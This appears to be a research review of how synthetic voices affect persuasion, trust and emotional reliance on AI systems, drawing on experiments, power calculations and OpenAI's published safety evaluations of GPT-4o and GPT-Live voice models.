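An advantage of 3 points for either gender would almost certainly have shown up, but an advantage of 1 point could easily have gone unnoticed. If a short call moves people by only 3 points, a 1-point advantage would be a third of the whole effect.

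The number of voices matters as well as the number of people. Busby and colleagues used 14 synthetic voices with different accents, so one odd voice would affect the result less. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) gives an example of the risk. It used introverted and extroverted versions of male and female voices, and listeners noticed the difference only between the female ones. The introverted male voice also had a noticeable Southern US accent, so listeners might have been reacting to the accent.

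Fourteen voices is still a small sample. Suppose there were seven of each gender, and that individual voices varied in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 1 point. This variation alone would give the comparison a margin of error of 1.96 × √(2 ÷ 7), or about 1.0 point. Including the variation between people would raise the margin to about 1.6 points. Recruiting more participants would not reduce the part due to the voices.

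Comparing all 14 voices individually would show more about the effect of sound than comparing the male and female averages. With about 300 people per voice, each voice's average would have a margin of error of 2.3 points. A difference of 6 or 7 points between some voices should therefore be visible, even if male and female voices were equally persuasive on average.

Gender could also matter in particular conversations, even though the average effect is null. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports "important penalties" for female voices that argued for positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. But Век describes the penalty as small and as coming from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing.

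Comparing male and female voices separately for each topic, side of the argument and gender of listener would take eight comparisons. If these were independent and the voice's gender made no difference, there would still be about a 34% chance of at least one false positive, which is good reason for caution. But a real penalty could also disappear in the overall average. If female voices lost 3 points in one of the four combinations of topic and side, and nothing in the others, their average loss would be 0.75 points, which is probably too small for this study to detect.

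An earlier experiment with typed conversations also suggests that the effect of gender depends on what someone says. *Perceived gender and political persuasion* set up an anonymous chat platform during the 2020 Democratic primaries and gave some people an avatar of the other gender. Women presented as men did not become more influential, and may have become less so. The paper suggests that people lose influence when their apparent gender does not match their language. In the phone experiment, every AI caller had the same prompt, so any mismatch came from the position the caller argued for.

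A developer offering a voice product in male and female versions may therefore be able to use one persuasion score for both in ordinary conversation. Using one score would be riskier for a campaign about defence, where a gender stereotype might change the result.

### The same group's experiments in text

Busby and five of his co-authors had already studied written AI persuasion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 argued against participants' opinions on immigration in one experiment and on politics in school classrooms in another. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing their mind.

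Most of these treatments moved opinion 2.5 to 4 points more than a control AI message or chat designed not to affect views. The exception was motivational interviewing about immigration, which had no significant effect. Conversations were not clearly more persuasive than single messages, nor were tailored messages clearly more so than generic ones.

Comparing these effects with the result of the phone calls would not isolate the effect of voice, because the experiments differed in too many other ways.

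| | Text experiments | Phone experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Date | May 2024 | May and June 2025 |
| Participants | 1,862 and 1,819, from CloudResearch | About 4,300, from Verasight |
| Issues | Immigration, politics in classrooms | Defence spending, aid to the poor |
| Contact with the AI | One message or six typed turns | Call of two to three minutes |
| AI's apparent gender | No explicit cue | Male or female voice |

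The phone calls had different effects on the two issues, so the choice of issue alone prevents a direct comparison. The setting may matter too. Participants in the text experiments encountered GPT-4 during an online survey, when they were already looking at the screen, whereas someone who answers a phone may be cooking or watching a child. Argyle and colleagues warn that the effects they measured might be smaller in ordinary life, where people have more distractions.

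The text experiments are more useful for judging what a short call can achieve. An AI that talks for half to two-thirds of a two- or three-minute call, at 150 words a minute, says 150 to 300 words, about the length of one written message. In these experiments, a single message worked as well as a conversation, so a short call might lose little persuasive effect by leaving no time for a long discussion.

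Conversation did add to the effect of a written message in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, but those conversations averaged nine minutes. Contact with the AI in Argyle and colleagues' experiments lasted a few minutes at most. Interaction may need more time than that to increase persuasion. If so, a test based on two-minute calls would underestimate how persuasive a product is when people talk to it for half an hour.

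Argyle and colleagues also suggest that conversations between people may persuade through social pressure or a personal bond, rather than by making someone think harder about the arguments. Similarly, they suggest that tailoring may work only when it brings two people closer. Typed messages from a chatbot create little social pressure or closeness. A voice might create more, so conversation and tailoring could have effects in speech that these experiments did not detect in text.

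Their method, applied to transcripts of the phone calls, would also show whether GPT-4o argued differently when people heard a man's voice or a woman's. To check that their four treatments differed in approach and not in substance, they had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence. They then converted the full texts and the summaries into sets of numbers that represent meaning, and plotted both. The full texts formed distinct groups but the summaries overlapped, which suggests that the treatments made much the same arguments.

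### Sounding confident

Voices differ in delivery as well as gender. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) found evidence across four experiments that people can persuade others by deliberately changing their pitch, volume and other features of their speech. These changes could work even when attempts to choose more persuasive language did not.

In *How the voice persuades*, speakers who tried to persuade with their voice tended to talk more loudly and vary their volume more. Listeners heard this as confidence and took it as a sign that the speaker strongly believed in the position, which made them more likely to accept it. The evidence on volume comes from an exploratory analysis across the experiments and a further experiment that replicated the result.

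Words may still matter. In *Change Your Voice, Change Others' Minds*, a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the researchers point out that their speakers were well educated and already moderately persuasive without working on their language. They may have had little room to improve it.

Van Zant and Berger explain the difference by arguing that people often notice persuasive language and resist it. A customer may bristle at "you won't find a better deal" but not notice that the salesperson has begun to speak more firmly. If a confident tone makes people accept a claim without examining it, the influence is closer to manipulation than to persuasion by argument, especially when the speaker has no grounds for confidence. This can happen with AI voice because a speech synthesiser can read a guess in the same assured voice as a verified figure.

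The explanation may not apply fully to AI, because it depends on listeners thinking that the speaker believes something. People who know they are talking to software may not think it has convictions. They might still take a confident voice as a sign that the information is correct, or they might ignore how it sounds. Van Zant and Berger studied human speakers, so we can't tell from their experiments how people would respond to a confident AI voice.

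Listeners set the overall volume on a phone or headphones, so a synthetic voice can't reliably be louder than they want. It can still stress some words and soften others. A monotone voice reading the same script would lose that variation in emphasis.

*Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) found that speakers sounded more confident when their pitch dropped at the end of a statement instead of rising as it does in a question, but this made them more persuasive only under some conditions. The paper also cites earlier research that links confidence or persuasiveness to faster speech, lower pitch and greater volume.

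Dolan mentions two experiments from 2015 in which voters tended to prefer candidates with lower voices, which they associated with strength and competence. This preference need not make male voices more persuasive on the phone, because voters choosing a candidate are judging a person, while someone discussing defence spending can accept an argument without admiring the caller. A female synthetic voice can sound confident through its pace, emphasis and intonation. The phone experiment's null result for gender is compatible with a large effect of confidence if the male and female callers sounded equally sure of themselves.

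### Voices that resemble the listener's

A voice might persuade some listeners more than others because it sounds like their own. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, and her colleagues studied this for a paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. Hyun told Nautilus in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that people are more inclined to trust and follow recommendations in a voice like theirs. She suggested that familiar voices may seem safer or signal that the speaker belongs to the same group.

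The researchers first calculated how closely the voices of entrepreneurs and investors matched on *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask for investment. They then studied fundraising videos on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They had no recordings of the potential backers, so they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to an average human voice, which they expected to sound familiar to most people. Similarity in timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume, still mattered after they accounted for gender and pitch.

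Neither source of data isolates the effect of similarity well. An investor and an entrepreneur who sound alike may have grown up in the same region or share a social background, and either could make a deal more likely. On Kickstarter, backers may prefer ordinary voices, whether or not those voices resemble their own. Hyun's team also ran experiments with AI voices that resembled participants' voices without copying them exactly, and she said these were more persuasive. Such experiments can give better evidence because researchers choose which voice each person hears.

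Similarity between a voice and a listener's own voice could affect persuasion even if every voice were equally persuasive on average. The invented figures below show persuasion effects in points for two voices and two groups of listeners of equal size. Group A sounds more like voice A, and group B sounds more like voice B.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears voice A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
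| Everyone hears voice B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Each group hears the voice like its own | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An experiment that assigned the voices at random and compared their average persuasiveness would find no difference, but a product that matched its voice to each user would be 20% more persuasive than one that used a single voice. Voice assistants already receive recordings of their users' speech, so a company could in principle match voices to users. Hyun said it is unclear what companies do with those recordings.

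She expects similarity to matter most when listeners have little else to judge a speaker by. They have less to go on in a call from a stranger than in a long discussion with a familiar assistant. The benefit may disappear if the match is too close, or if people learn that a company has deliberately imitated them, because the voice could then seem creepy.

### Tone and emotion in synthetic speech

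The effect of a voice's gender can depend on its age, so an experiment that averaged across ages might find no effect of gender. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) reports that when a voice assistant recommended for or against a product, people found middle-aged male voices and younger female voices more persuasive than other types and were more likely to follow their advice. Participants described the middle-aged male voices as calm, confident and knowledgeable, while some found female voices friendlier and more soothing.

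In a study of phone scams, the words seemed to matter more than the voice. Researchers at Harvard Kennedy School, Meta and elsewhere asked 4,100 US adults to judge recorded calls made by people and by six commercial voice systems. Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) reports that each step up in a caller's rated persuasiveness multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.58. One step would raise a 10% chance of complying to about 22%. How human the voice sounded made no difference once the analysis accounted for persuasiveness and the other ratings.

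That result does not show that only the script mattered. Participants heard the words and the voice together, so their ratings of persuasiveness could reflect either. If an urgent or natural voice makes a caller seem more persuasive, adjusting for persuasiveness removes that effect. Playing the same script in different voices and comparing how many people comply would avoid this problem. Participants also judged recordings of someone else's call, so they were not under pressure to answer a caller themselves.

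There is even less evidence on emotion in synthetic speech. *When Artificial Intelligence Voices Human Concerns* studied how people respond to climate messages in an AI voice, but used only a female voice from a Chinese news app, which its researchers say may have sounded unnatural. The emphasis Voorveld and colleagues tested can make a sentence easier to follow without making it more emotional. The concern OpenAI's red teamers raised about emphatic speech is therefore still largely untested.

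An experiment could test how the emotion in a voice and the quality of an argument interact. Researchers would record a strong and a weak argument for the same policy, each in a calm and an alarmed voice, and randomly assign people to hear one of the four recordings. If the alarmed voice made the strong argument 4 points more persuasive but did nothing for the weak one, it would probably be helping people notice good reasons. If it added 4 points to both, it would be persuading people regardless of how good the reasons were, which is closer to manipulation.

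To distinguish those two results with 80% power, the experiment would need about 780 people per group, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points:

4 × 2.8² × 20² ÷ 4² = 784

The total of about 3,100 is smaller than the number of people Busby and colleagues recruited for their phone calls.

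## Trust in and reliance on a system that speaks

Persuasion tests usually measure how far opinions move in one conversation, which could miss much of a voice's influence. Someone might keep the same opinion but trust the system more, talk to it more often or stop checking its answers. Experiments show that people judge a speaker's mind more favorably when they hear the words than when they read them. There is much less evidence that this impression changes what they believe.

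### Hearing a speaker think

For *The Sound of Intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015), 18 business students recorded short pitches to the employer they most wanted to work for. The researchers then asked 162 visitors to a Chicago museum to play the employer. Each visitor watched a video of one pitch, heard only the audio, or read a transcript.

On a scale from −5 to 5, listeners rated the candidates' intellect at 0.91 on average, while readers of the same words rated it at −0.70. Listeners also said they were more likely to hire the candidate (4.34 versus 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 10). Adding the picture made no measurable difference. The students had predicted that employers would judge their spoken and written pitches about equally.

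Schroeder and Epley argue that changes in tone, pace and pitch let a listener hear someone thinking. In later experiments, actors or untrained adults read out pitches that candidates had written, and the candidates again seemed more intelligent than they did in writing. The voice therefore did not have to belong to the writer, just as a cascaded voice system uses separate components to write and speak the words. But the readers were human, and a flat synthetic voice might lose much of the benefit. In related work by the same researchers, listeners thought a speaker less thoughtful when an actor read the speech with little feeling.

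An employer is judging the candidate's mind, so a better impression almost directly improves the candidate's chance of getting the job. But someone listening to an argument about the minimum wage can find the speaker intelligent and still disagree.

Schroeder, Kardas and Epley studied disagreement in *The Humanizing Voice* (2017). In their first experiment, six people with strong opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan or music explained their views on camera, and almost 300 other participants watched, heard or read one of the explanations. These participants then rated the speaker from −3 to 3 on traits people associate with being human.

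| | Heard the speaker | Read the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed: reason and refinement | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Disagreed: warmth and depth | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Agreed: reason and refinement | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Agreed: warmth and depth | 0.96 | 1.15 |

Hearing the speaker improved both ratings among people who disagreed. Among those who agreed, the two ratings moved in opposite directions. *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the results for agreement as less consistent across the first three experiments. A fourth experiment suggested that intonation and pauses help explain why speakers seem more human than writers.

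A voice would be most useful with people who disagree, since they are the ones a persuader mainly needs to reach. But the researchers measured what listeners thought of the speaker, not whether the speech had changed their minds. They asked participants for their opinions only before the speech, to establish who disagreed with whom. The Washington Post, in *Science shows why it's important to speak — not write*, nevertheless reported that a voice is "more persuasive than the written word" on controversial subjects.

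### Fast replies and the feeling of connection

The closest evidence on latency comes from conversations between people. In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2022), people enjoyed conversations more and felt more connected to their partner when the gaps between turns were shorter. In the first study, 66 people each talked to ten strangers of the same gender about anything they liked, according to Dartmouth, where the research took place. The partner's speed mattered more than the participant's own. According to Chicago Booth's *Conversation bubbles as puzzle pieces*, people take a quick reply as a sign that the other person is interested and paying attention.

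These results are correlational. Fast replies may create a sense of connection, but people who already get on may also reply faster. Researchers have tested the first possibility by shortening or lengthening the gaps in recorded conversations, and listeners perceived more connection when the gaps were short. This shows a causal effect on listeners, but the effect on the people talking may differ.

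In human conversation, the gap between turns is typically about 200 milliseconds. People can reply that quickly only by predicting what their partner is about to say, so a fast reply is a fairly reliable sign of attention. GPT-4o's average response time of 320 milliseconds is a result of its engineering, and it would answer a bored user as quickly as an enthusiastic one. If people interpret its speed as they would a person's, a voice assistant could seem more interested in them than a slower system that says the same words.

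The effect of latency may weaken as people get used to the assistant. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* found that familiarity changes how people experience silence. A test that uses only first conversations could therefore overstate how much latency matters to regular users.

None of the conversation studies measured whether quick replies made people more likely to agree. A developer could test this by giving half the participants a voice product that answers in 0.3 seconds and the other half the same product, with the same voice and instructions, but a two-second delay. The developer could then measure how connected participants felt and how much their opinions changed.

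### Synthetic voices and belief in their answers

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) comes closer to measuring belief. Its 2,165 American participants clicked a button to ask a simulated language model 20 preset questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers on screen, and a randomly chosen group also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The experiment also varied whether an answer began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

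People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more humanlike. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, think it less risky to rely on the answers, or say they were less likely to check them elsewhere. The system's use of "I" had no general effect on perceived accuracy, although it made answers about medications seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate.

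An accuracy rating measures how far people believe an answer is true, so this is evidence that speech can make the same words more credible. It is weaker evidence of reliance, because someone who thinks an answer is a little more accurate may still intend to check it, which gives them some protection if it is wrong. The paper's discussion warns that people believe information is "more accurate and less risky" when a system has humanlike features, but for voice, the experiment supports only the claim about accuracy.

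People who rated the system as more humanlike also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. Both ratings came from the same person, so the correlation may simply reflect that some people give generous ratings. The voice was randomly assigned, and it raised ratings of humanlikeness but did not detectably raise trust. However, the increase in humanlikeness was only about a sixth of a standard deviation, estimated from the published test statistic and assuming equal group sizes, so any resulting effect on trust could easily have been too small to detect.

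Participants heard the answers while the text was displayed, and they did not speak. The result therefore applies better to an assistant that displays its answers while reading them aloud than to a phone call. The answers also gave practical information, which people have less reason to resist than an argument against their politics.

A chatbot can build trust through text alone. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else thinks or feels) predicted trust and a sense of closeness across more than 2,000 conversations with language models. A voice gives a system another way to sound warm, but a text chatbot can already do that with words. Speech may therefore add less to trust than a comparison with a cold, formal chatbot would suggest.

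Trust can also affect whether people protect themselves. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, from the University of Kansas School of Business, reports research linking humanlike voices to greater enjoyment, which in turn went with lower perceived security risk and less intention to stop using the assistant. These outcomes are self-reported feelings and plans, not records of what people disclosed or whether they stopped using the assistant. The causation could also run the other way, since people may find it easier to enjoy an assistant they already consider safe.

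If the explanation is right, a pleasant voice could lead people to tell an assistant things they would otherwise keep private. An opinion survey would not detect these disclosures, but someone could later use them to manipulate those users.

### Four weeks with text or voice

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o, some testers spoke to the model in ways that suggested a bond, and one told it that this was their last day together. OpenAI thought these cases appeared harmless but wanted to study the possible effects over longer periods. It suggested that talking to an AI might help lonely people but also reduce their need for other people. The concern is emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to an AI system or dependence on it for emotional support. OpenAI now also tests GPT-Live for emotional reliance.

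Researchers at MIT and OpenAI then ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

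Both voices used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with extra instructions, which are printed in full in OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The engaging voice was told to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was told to be formal and efficient, and to keep an even tone whatever the user's mood. These instructions affect word choice as well as sound, so the trial compared two spoken personalities rather than two ways of delivering the same reply.

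In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice initially seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. The revised version reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, so the early advantage of voice is no longer a reliable finding.

One reason for caution about the earlier result is that participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Suppose an engaging voice persuades mildly lonely people to talk for an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Heavy users in the voice group would then be less lonely than heavy users in the text group, even if the voice had helped nobody. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable as a whole, but not their heavy users.

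The null result leaves room for small effects. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the smallest difference between two modes that the trial could detect with 80% power was roughly:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

Adjusting for people's answers at the start would reduce this figure somewhat. The trial therefore makes a large average effect of voice over four weeks unlikely, but it could have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

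An average can also hide serious effects on a few people. In OpenAI's companion study, which covered over 3 million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users, a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. If a voice raised dependence by a full standard deviation in 3% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 17,400 people per group (15.7 ÷ 0.03²). Monitoring the most affected users of a released product may be more practical than running a trial of that size.

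In the revised results, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever mode they were assigned. Heavy use may have caused the harm, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more. The study can't separate these explanations because it randomised the mode but not the amount of use. The same limit applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more and were more socially attracted to it were more dependent on it.

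The trial measured four outcomes, none of which was a change of opinion. A person could become dependent on ChatGPT without adopting any of its views, or follow its advice on everything without feeling lonely or attached. The trial is useful evidence about emotional reliance, but it does not show whether weeks of spoken conversation make ChatGPT's later arguments more convincing.

### When liking a voice does not mean following it

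Trust should matter more to persuasion when people can't easily judge a claim for themselves. A listener who can't check a medical statistic has to decide whether the source is reliable, and months of good advice from an assistant could make it seem so. But much of the research on voices doesn't test whether trust leads people to accept such claims. *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants*, for example, varied a voice's intonation and speed in an experiment with 580 people. It relied on participants' own reports of how attracted they felt to the assistant, how human it seemed and whether they trusted it.

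Studies that measured both liking and compliance suggest that people can like one system more but follow another's advice. Век describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni for a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In the first, people answered questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more human the AI seemed, the less often they changed their answers. The second used spoken advice on moral problems, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged you. People preferred the humanlike voice but were more likely to follow the robotic one.

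Scott-Sharoni suspected that people regard machines as more objective than humans, and that an AI loses this advantage when it seems too human. Her third experiment was a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or act selfishly. People cooperated less and less with the humanlike AI, while their cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady. In her fourth experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, the humanlike AI again had less influence on what people did. Without sample sizes or effect sizes, it is hard to judge how large or certain these differences were.

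These results seem to conflict with those of Voorveld and colleagues, who found that a more natural voice improved attitudes to a brand, partly because it seemed more human. The different tasks may explain this. People who like a speaker can easily come to like the coffee it recommends, but liking a speaker is a poor reason to change an answer to a factual question. A warm voice could therefore help an advertiser but reduce a medical adviser's influence. Nobody has tested both tasks with the same voices, so this explanation is a guess. Scott-Sharoni's experiments also compared more humanlike AI with less humanlike AI, rather than speech with text.

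The New Jersey Institute of Technology reports that, in its study with Penn State University, people enjoyed a voice assistant more when they identified with its personality, but were also much more critical of the information it gave them and would even reassess beliefs they already held. People may pay more attention to an assistant they enjoy, which could make it more persuasive if its evidence is good and less persuasive if its evidence is bad.

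Because people misjudge how much an AI has persuaded them, a study of long-term trust would also need to measure their opinions. Researchers could randomly assign people to use an assistant in text or voice for two months, then have it argue about a subject it had never raised with them. Newcomers would read or hear the same argument in their first conversation. The invented figures below show persuasion effects in points.

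| | Newcomers | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 | 9 |
| Voice | 8 | 12 |

A test with newcomers would show no difference between text and voice. After two months, familiarity would have added 4 points to the effect of voice and 1 point to the effect of text, so voice would lead by 3 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of the four groups to detect this pattern reliably, and half of the participants would have to keep using the assistant for two months. Researchers would also need to survey anyone who stopped using it.

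Reliance could also increase influence without making any single conversation more persuasive, because people who depend on an assistant talk to it more often. In OpenAI's 2024 study, a spoken conversation with GPT-4o had an immediate effect of 5.74%, of which a seventh remained after a week. Suppose that every conversation adds the same 5.74% and that each effect fades at a constant rate. The combined effect just after a conversation would eventually level off at:

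One conversation a week: 5.74 ÷ (1 − 1/7) ≈ 6.7%

One conversation a day: 5.74 ÷ (1 − (1/7)^(1/7)) ≈ 24%

The daily figure is almost certainly too high, since the fifth conversation about the same party would repeat arguments from the first four, and most people would lose patience. But it shows that frequency can matter more than a modest difference between speech and text. A voice product that was 20% less persuasive per conversation could still have a much larger total effect if people used it every day instead of every week. A single-session score, in text or voice, doesn't measure how often people will come back.

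### Borrowing someone else's voice

A cloned voice can exploit the trust people already have in someone else, whereas an assistant has to earn its users' trust. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The caller told them to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting then. The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the imitation, and the US Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million.

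The call was manipulation rather than persuasion because it worked through a false claim about who was speaking. Its argument was poor and would probably have convinced few people if an unknown caller had made it. The call also did not need to change anyone's opinion of Biden. A voter who admired him might have stayed at home for that reason and still admired him afterwards, and a survey of political attitudes would have recorded no effect.

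To measure this risk, researchers would have to find out how many people accept the false identity and how much that belief changes what they do. If 60% of listeners believed the caller was the president, and that belief made them 5 percentage points more likely to stay at home, the call would reduce turnout among all listeners by 3 points (0.6 × 5). A persuasion score for the same system speaking as itself would not help estimate either of the first two numbers.

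The safeguards for voice also differ from those for text. OpenAI limited GPT-4o to a set of approved voices because, in rare cases during testing, the model had unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A separate classifier checks whether the output matches the approved voice and stops the conversation if it doesn't. OpenAI reported that this classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests.

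## GPT-Live and what developers test in voice products now

OpenAI tested GPT-Live, the voice model it released on 8 July 2026, for unsafe answers and for how pleasant it was to talk to. OpenAI reports no study of whether talking to GPT-Live changes people's opinions. It had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, so its severe-risk assessment of GPT-Live covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

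### The product and its later versions

GPT-Live launched in two sizes, GPT-Live-1 for paying ChatGPT users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. The language-tutoring company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Because it interrupts less, GPT-Live may put listeners under less pressure than its predecessor did. But if it says "mhmm" while someone is explaining a conspiracy theory, that could sound like agreement.

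OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, in matched spoken conversations of five to ten minutes. The comparison covered turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and overall preference. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and the mini version 69.2% of the time, according to the article *One model talks another one thinks*. OpenAI could have used a similar set-up to measure persuasion by adding a control group and asking an opinion question before and after each conversation. Preference scores can't replace that measurement, because people's impressions of an AI are a poor guide to how much it has changed their opinions, as Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism showed.

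OpenAI replaced both models within months. GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip reached ChatGPT on 15 October, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026). The update added new voices, including Bubbie, an English voice inspired by grandmothers. Likable and unlikable speakers can have very different effects, so a persuasion score measured with one voice might not apply to another.

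In November, OpenAI announced it would switch off ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December and move their users to GPT-Live. It also said voice use had nearly doubled since July, according to Exame's *ChatGPT encerra modo de voz Avançado; GPT-Live vira padrão* (2026). Standard was the cascaded mode, so ChatGPT will no longer offer the kind of voice conversation that text persuasion scores apply to most easily.

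### Safety scores for spoken requests

OpenAI built two sets of spoken test requests for its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). One set came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and OpenAI took steps to remove personal information from them. For the other, it generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. Both sets concentrate on cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often GPT-Live gives unsafe answers in ordinary use.

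A higher score means safer answers. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM).

| | Real recordings: AVM | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: AVM | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
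| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

GPT-Live-1 scored at least as well as its predecessor on everything except emotional reliance in the real recordings. If the scores are shares of safe answers, the share of unsafe answers there rose by half, from 12% to 18%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and notes that it is not statistically significant.

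Whether a drop of 0.06 is significant depends on the number of requests, which OpenAI does not give. If the two models' results were independent, the drop would reach the usual 5% level with about this many requests per model:

n = 1.96² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 270

The set therefore probably contained fewer than 270 requests on emotional reliance. Detecting a real drop of this size with 80% power would take about 550 requests. The drop could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real decline.

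The drop is also harder to dismiss because the choice of requests should have favored GPT-Live-1. OpenAI picked cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal answers, so the test contains fewer of the new model's own weak spots.

On the synthetic requests, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91 for emotional reliance. OpenAI warns that good results on this set may not carry over to real use, where conversations often are more ambiguous, have a longer history and include repeated attempts to get unsafe answers. Attachment usually builds over many conversations, so the real recordings are probably the better guide to emotional reliance.

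The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, seems to have declined again. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new models got worse in four areas, including emotional reliance and mental health, and OpenAI plans to investigate why. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, which relies on an analysis by the website i-SCOOP, describes the four declines in the ChatGPT version as significant. It also says the version for outside developers improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories.

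Neither report gives the scores, so the size of the changes is unclear. But if the accounts are right, two versions of a voice model with the same name moved in opposite directions on safety. Developers should be even more cautious about assuming a text model's score will hold for a different voice model.

### What a score for emotional reliance measures

OpenAI first built its emotional reliance test for text. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a language model grades each reply and checks it for anything that the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment disallow. OpenAI later added the test to its standard checks before a release, according to the same addendum.

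A test of this kind measures what the model says to people who may be vulnerable, not whether they become attached to it. A model could avoid every forbidden phrase and still have a voice that lonely people find hard to stop talking to, which is why the four-week trial of ChatGPT included questions for the users themselves. OpenAI has said that it will monitor emotional reliance among GPT-Live's users over a longer period. That could reveal patterns that don't show up in single replies, such as someone talking to the assistant for three hours every evening.

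The tests also seem to have left out much of the sound. OpenAI says it transcribed the real recordings, then generated the model's responses and evaluated them. If the steps happened in that order, GPT-Live may have received a transcript instead of the recording. It did receive the synthetic requests as audio. OpenAI does not say it graded how the replies sounded in either case.

A grader working from text, as in OpenAI's refusal tests of GPT-4o, would miss a pleading tone. Scoring one reply at a time also misses how a full-duplex model behaves while the user is talking, such as when it murmurs agreement and when it interrupts.

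### Scams and manipulation

Red teamers from inside and outside OpenAI also tried to make GPT-Live misbehave. They worked in several languages, and they left out the product's external safeguards to test only the model's training. They started before the model had any safety training, to find out how it behaved by default, and completed two more rounds as the safeguards improved. The risks they tested included scams and manipulation, emotional reliance, impersonation and voices that sound like a child's.

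OpenAI gives no figures for any of this. It says that areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed more work after the early findings, and that the model already followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation. It does not say how GPT-Live did on scams and manipulation, only that later rounds confirmed that OpenAI's fixes for the problems found were robust.

Even if it produced figures, red teaming would measure something different from a persuasion study. A red teamer who asks GPT-Live to pose as a bank's fraud department learns whether it will comply. OpenAI would need to test the model on listeners to find out how many would hand over their account details. A model that agreed to every such request but sounded ridiculous could be less dangerous than one that rarely agreed but was very convincing when it did.

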